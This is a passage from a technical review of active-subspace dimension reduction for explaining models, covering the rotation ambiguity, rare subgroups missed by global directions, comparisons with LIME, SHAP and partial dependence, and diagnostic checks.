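With two or more active directions, data can identify the subspace but not the individual directions, as Li pointed out. Let Q be any rotation of the n active variables, which means an n × n matrix with QQᵀ = I. Replace W₁ with W₁Q, and replace g with g̃(y) = g(Qy). Then

g̃((W₁Q)ᵀx) = g(QQᵀW₁ᵀx) = g(W₁ᵀx).

Different pairs of directions can describe the same model and give the same prediction for every input. For example, one of Sani and colleagues' simulations contains the term (γ₁ᵀx)² + (γ₂ᵀx)², where γ₁ and γ₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. This term is the squared length of the part of x that lies in their plane, so any other perpendicular pair of length 1 in that plane gives the same formula. Because nothing distinguishes γ₁ and γ₂ from the alternatives, Sani and colleagues score their estimates by comparing planes instead of directions.

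A defender of active subspaces can answer that the method doesn't return an arbitrary pair. If the eigenvalues differ, the eigenvectors of C are unique apart from their signs, and the first is the direction of the largest mean squared slope. That is correct, but the steepest direction need not be the most readable one. Suppose u and v are two recognisable combinations of a model's inputs, at right angles to each other, and the output is

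u + v + ½u².

If u and v vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, the part of C for these two directions has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, and the active variables are a = 0.85u + 0.53v and b = 0.53u − 0.85v. The output is a curve plus a straight line when written in u and v, and a reader can understand each part separately. Rewriting it in a and b introduces a product of the two variables, neither of which the reader would recognise.

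The analyst can therefore look for a better rotation. Varimax, a standard technique from factor analysis, chooses the rotation that makes the squared weights as unequal as possible, so that each direction has a few large weights and many small ones. For example, take a model with four inputs and the active directions

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

Rotating the directions (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). The original directions correspond to the total of all four inputs and the difference between two pairs. The rotated directions correspond to each pair separately, which makes them easier to name.

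Rotation can only reveal sparsity that is already there. With two directions and 100 inputs, some rotation will always set one of the 200 weights to zero, but the other 199 may all stay nonzero. With a single direction there is nothing to rotate. The analyst could instead delete small weights and accept some loss of accuracy. If the output is linear and the inputs are independent with equal variances, deleting weights whose squares add up to 1% of the total loses 1% of the output's variance. If all 100 weights are equal, deleting 50 of them loses half the variance.

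Cai and colleagues avoid having to name directions after the fact. They start from a combination that already has a name, such as a ratio of excitation to inhibition, and find the direction u of length 1 that best represents it. They then compute

‖W₁ᵀu‖²,

the share of u's squared length that lies inside the active subspace. Rotating the active directions doesn't change this number. It is 1 if the named combination lies entirely inside the subspace, and n/m on average for a random direction, where n is the number of active directions and m the number of inputs.

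When a neural network summarised the recordings in the seizure model, the balance between two driving inputs had a median overlap of 0.998 with a single active direction, compared with an average of 0.33 for a random direction. Cai and colleagues also compared each overlap with the overlaps they got by reassigning the same weights to different parameters. The model has only three free parameters, which allows six such directions, so a combination could rank first by chance one time in six. In their second model, which simulates the brain's response to unexpected sounds, none of the three named combinations lay reliably inside the active subspace.

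Some active directions can be easier to interpret than others, even in the same model. Wycoff fitted a regression tree to mortality data on 14,407 people, with 90 variables each, and computed C from the tree's estimated gradients. The first active direction was essentially age. The next two were harder to interpret because they mixed many variables, and a weighted sum of dozens of blood measurements has no everyday name even though each measurement does.

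People can sometimes interpret a direction in pixel space by viewing it as an image, even though pixels have no names. In *SLISEMAP*, Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022) explained a neural network that tells handwritten 2s from 3s. Their method fits a simple model, with one weight per pixel, around every image and places images with similar simple models close together on a two-dimensional map. For one group of digits, the weights drawn as a picture highlight the lower curve of the 3, which readers can recognise. This works partly because the digits in that dataset are centred, so the curve is always in roughly the same place.

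Sani and colleagues accept that some combinations will stay unreadable and separate them from the rest. Their example is predicting how long patients stay in intensive care after heart surgery. The predictor has the form

h(x_A) + r(γᵀx_B).

Here x_A contains a few variables that doctors already use, h is a simple function such as a weighted sum, and x_B contains everything else in the patient's record. The columns of γ reduce x_B to a few combinations, and r can be any function of them. In seven of eight simulated settings, this predictor was more accurate than both a linear regression and a model that sums one curve per input, though some of the margins were small. In the setting with the largest gain over both, its error was 1.6, compared with 6.1 and 5.1.

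These researchers use dimension reduction to make a predictor more interpretable. They still call r an "uninterpretable residual", even though it depends on few directions, so they don't regard the reduced variables as readable. The residual is useful anyway, because a doctor who sees a large r knows that the simple score alone would be far off for that patient.

### Can a person grasp g?

An analyst can plot a function of one active variable as a curve and a function of two as a contour map, but no comparable picture exists for five. A table with ten levels of each variable has 10 entries for one variable, 100 for two and 100,000 for five. The analyst could plot two of the five variables while holding the other three constant, but covering every combination of five settings for those three would take 125 plots.

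Five variables are still manageable if g is a sum of five curves, because a reader can study one curve at a time. The function g may have this form under some rotations but not others, as in the earlier example u + v + ½u². An analyst with more than two directions therefore has a second reason to search for a good rotation, but may have to choose between simple weights and a simple g.

Reducing a complicated function to one direction can make it easy to understand. If the output is the square of the sum of 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairwise interactions to list, but the summary plot is a parabola. Wycoff found something similar in the mortality data, where the tree's predictions formed a fairly simple S-shaped surface over a two-dimensional active subspace. He points out that looking only at single variables and pairs would not have revealed it. A reader of that plot can understand g without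 knowing what one of the axes means.

Some functions are easy to grasp but have no low-dimensional active subspace. Björklund and colleagues use the function

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃),

with a fourth input that has no effect. Anyone can understand "the largest of the three". But the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) where x₁ is largest, (0, 1, 0, 0) where x₂ is, and (0, 0, 1, 0) where x₃ is. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, C has the eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. There is no gap before the fourth, so the method keeps three directions, too many for a summary plot. Plotting the output against the average of the three inputs would account for only about 60% of the variance. Their own method sorts the data into three groups, in each of which the output equals one input, and a reader can work out the rule from that.

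A small number of directions is neither necessary nor sufficient for a function to be easy to understand. Reducing a model to a single active variable y doesn't help much if g(y) has 50 irregular peaks.

### Does the approximation hold in the cases that matter?

Consider a model with three independent standard normal inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The output is x₂ if x₃ is above 2.33, which happens for 1% of inputs, and x₁ otherwise. For example, x₃ might be a blood marker that identifies a rare condition.

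If we ignore the boundary between the groups, the gradient is (1, 0, 0) for 99% of inputs and (0, 1, 0) for 1%. The eigenvalues of C are then 0.99, 0.01 and 0. With a gap this large, most analysts would keep only x₁. The best prediction from x₁ alone is g(x₁) = 0.99x₁, which reproduces 98% of the variance.

| | Common group (99%) | Rare group (1%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of g | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
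| Mean squared error of always predicting 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the rare group, g predicts worse than a constant because it relies on an input that has no effect there, while the discarded direction determines every output. The summary plot would show a nearly perfect line with a few stray points, and an analyst might dismiss those points as noise.

Keeping the second direction lowers the overall error only from 0.0199 to 0.0198, even with the best prediction from x₁ and x₂, which is 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂. A person who doesn't know x₃ can't tell which of the two inputs to use, and C gives x₃ no weight, just as it gave none to the switching inputs in Xiong and colleagues' four-region test.

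Smoothing the jump changes the result. If the output moves gradually from x₁ to x₂ as x₃ increases by 0.01, the slope along x₃ in that narrow strip is so steep that its eigenvalue is about 5.3, the largest of the three. An analyst who kept only one direction would choose x₃, which predicts nothing by itself because the average output is zero for every value of x₃. Keeping all three directions would avoid this error, but it would not reduce the dimension, since the model has only three inputs.

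An analyst who knows about the rare group can choose a different input distribution ρ. Wycoff describes active subspaces as a family of analyses, one for each choice of ρ, which may lead to different conclusions. If ρ covers only the rare group, the leading direction is x₂. If ρ gives the groups equal probability, the gap between the eigenvalues for x₁ and x₂ disappears. Changing ρ works well for groups that someone has thought of, but whether a sample includes any other group depends on chance. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% probability of containing nobody from the rare group, and a sample of 300 still has a 5% probability.

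Even without rare groups, directions averaged over all inputs may describe individual cases poorly. Cai and colleagues tested this on their auditory model with five free parameters. For each real brain recording, they found the 36 most similar simulations, computed a local active subspace from them, and compared it with the global one. They measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 (identical subspaces) to 1 (perpendicular subspaces).

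| Summary of the recordings | Mismatch, one direction | Mismatch, two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked features | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Principal components | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Expected for unrelated subspaces | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The mismatches were no larger for real recordings than for simulated ones, so Cai and colleagues report no consistent sign that the real data were unusual. But in several rows the global directions are not much closer to the local ones than unrelated directions would be. Someone using the global directions to explain a single recording would often have the wrong ones.

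### What LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots answer

Other explanation methods ask different questions, so they can disagree with an active subspace without either being wrong.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It makes many small changes to the input, runs the black-box model on each changed input, and fits a simple model, often linear, to the outputs, giving more weight to points closer to the original input. The simple model's coefficients show how the prediction would respond to small changes. Palar and colleagues note that these coefficients can depend on how the analyst samples the changes and defines closeness.

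SHAP also explains one prediction at a time. It gives each input a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, and the shares always add up to that difference. An input's share is the average change in the expected output when that input's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the values could become known.

A partial dependence plot describes the whole model one input at a time. For each value of that input, the analyst draws the other inputs from the data and plots the average output.

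The model with the rare group shows how the answers differ. The input (1, 2, 3) belongs to the rare group because x₃ is above 2.33, and its output is 2. All the results below follow from the model's formula.

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active subspace, one direction | Along which combination does the output change most, on average? | x₁, which predicts 0.99 |
| Partial dependence | How does the average output change with one input? | Slope 0.99 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂; flat for x₃ |
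| LIME | What would small changes to this input do? | Slope 1 for x₂ and 0 for the others |
| SHAP | How much did each value move this prediction away from the average? | 0.495 for x₁, 1.01 for x₂, 0.495 for x₃ |

Both methods that average over all inputs miss the rule for the rare group. LIME finds the right input if its changes are too small to cross the boundary, but it does not show that x₃ matters. Only SHAP credits x₃. Because x₁ is the best guide to the output when x₃ is unknown, SHAP also credits x₁, even though x₁ has no effect in the rare group. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that changing x₁ would change the prediction.

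Local methods have the opposite weakness. Björklund and colleagues note that an explanation that suits one data item may be useless for the others. For a model that outputs exp(x̄), where x̄ is the average of 100 inputs, SHAP produces 100 numbers for every prediction. An active subspace gives one list of equal weights and one curve, from which a reader can predict any output. To rank inputs globally, analysts often average absolute SHAP values over many data items, but in the earlier example this average would again mostly describe the common group.

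Palar and colleagues favour methods that give each input a score, such as SHAP, for diagnosing engineering surrogates, though they accept that these methods take more computing time and may be less robust. They rate partial dependence plots as very easy to interpret, and LIME and SHAP as easy. They also list both LIME and SHAP as assuming independent inputs, so switching from active subspaces to either one doesn't solve the problem of correlated inputs.

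An analyst can also combine the two kinds of explanation, using an active subspace to describe the overall trend and a local method such as LIME or SHAP to explain inputs whose outputs lie far from the fitted curve. In the example, these inputs are the stray points in the summary plot.

### Do people understand the result?

A researcher who already knows the model can't tell by looking at the plot whether other people can read the directions or grasp g. Sinha (2017), in *Scalable black-box model explainability through low-dimensional visualizations*, used a method based on projection pursuit to explain individual predictions and a sum of curves to explain the model as a whole. Sinha designed the interactive displays to give users an intuitive understanding of a model's logic and limits, but only a test with users can show whether they do. Wycoff interprets the mortality plot himself and doesn't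 test whether other people could use it to predict mortality.

Palar and colleagues cite user evidence for a different method, Contextual Importance and Utility, which measures how much a prediction could change as one input varies within its local range. According to their survey, empirical studies confirm that people find these explanations easier to interpret. This evidence doesn't carry over to active subspaces, because users of those have to interpret a weighted combination of inputs rather than a score for each named input.

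In a simple, direct test of active subspaces, researchers could give one group of people the summary plot and the weights, and another group only a sample of inputs and outputs. Both groups would predict the output for new inputs and choose which of two changes would raise it. The new inputs should include some for which g is wrong, because an explanation can make people confident about those cases. If the first group did better overall but worse on these inputs, they would have learned g rather than the model.

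### Checks an analyst can run

Several checks on the original model require no human subjects.

The simplest test is to measure the error of the reduced model g on fresh runs. Besides the average error, the analyst should look at the largest errors and at the share of runs whose error exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand. If none of 1,000 random runs exceeds it, the true share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on any Poincaré constant, but it applies only to the distribution that produced the runs.

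A second check moves only the inactive directions. The analyst draws two inputs from ρ that have the same active variables but independently drawn inactive ones, and compares the outputs f and f′. For a fixed value of the active variables, the average of (f − f′)² is twice the variance of the output, so

½E[(f − f′)²] = E[Var(f | W₁ᵀx)].

The right-hand side is the mean squared error of the best possible g. The check therefore separates the error from discarding directions from curve-fitting error, which no choice of directions would remove.

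The individual differences are more informative than their average. In the model with the rare group, about 98% of such pairs have identical or nearly identical outputs. The other 2% or so have a root-mean-square difference of 1.4, because one input is in the rare group and the other isn't. This pattern suggests a hidden switch, since ordinary scatter would produce moderate differences in most pairs. The analyst can then look for the switch by examining the pairs whose outputs differ. With internal activations, such moves can produce combinations that no real input would, and the subspace-patching experiments showed how misleading the results can then be.

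The analyst should also report the error of g separately for every group that matters to users, such as a type of patient or an operating condition. A thousand random runs contain only about ten from a group that makes up 1% of inputs, so it is better to sample each group deliberately.

Repeating the analysis with other random seeds shows whether the directions are stable. Because of the rotation problem, the comparison has to be between subspaces rather than individual directions. If W₁ and V₁ come from two seeds and both have n columns, the sum of the squared entries of W₁ᵀV₁, divided by n, is 1 for identical subspaces and averages n/m for unrelated ones. Cai and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten seeds, running new simulations each time. In the auditory model, even the number of directions they kept changed between seeds. With the hand-picked features, they kept two directions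 for two seeds and one for the other eight. They kept two directions for four seeds with the neural network summary and for six seeds with principal components. They conclude that the active directions of this model should remain exploratory.

An analyst can change the seed for a trained network in two ways. Drawing a new sample of inputs for the same network tests the estimate of C, while retraining the network with a new seed tests whether the directions come from the task or only from that one network. Palar and colleagues describe the Rashomon effect, in which many substantively different models fit the same data equally well. If ten equally accurate networks have ten different active subspaces, each subspace may correctly describe its own network, but none is evidence about the process that produced the data.

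The last check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. A network with 100 inputs and 10 units in its first layer has at most 10 active directions, even with random weights. If its units apply a smooth function such as tanh and its initial weights are small, the untrained network is also nearly linear, so it has one dominant direction and a neat summary plot before it has learned anything. Having few directions is evidence of what a network has learned only if the untrained network has more. If both have the same number, the analyst can compare the directions and check whether g(W₁ᵀx) predicts both the network's outputs and the correct answers.
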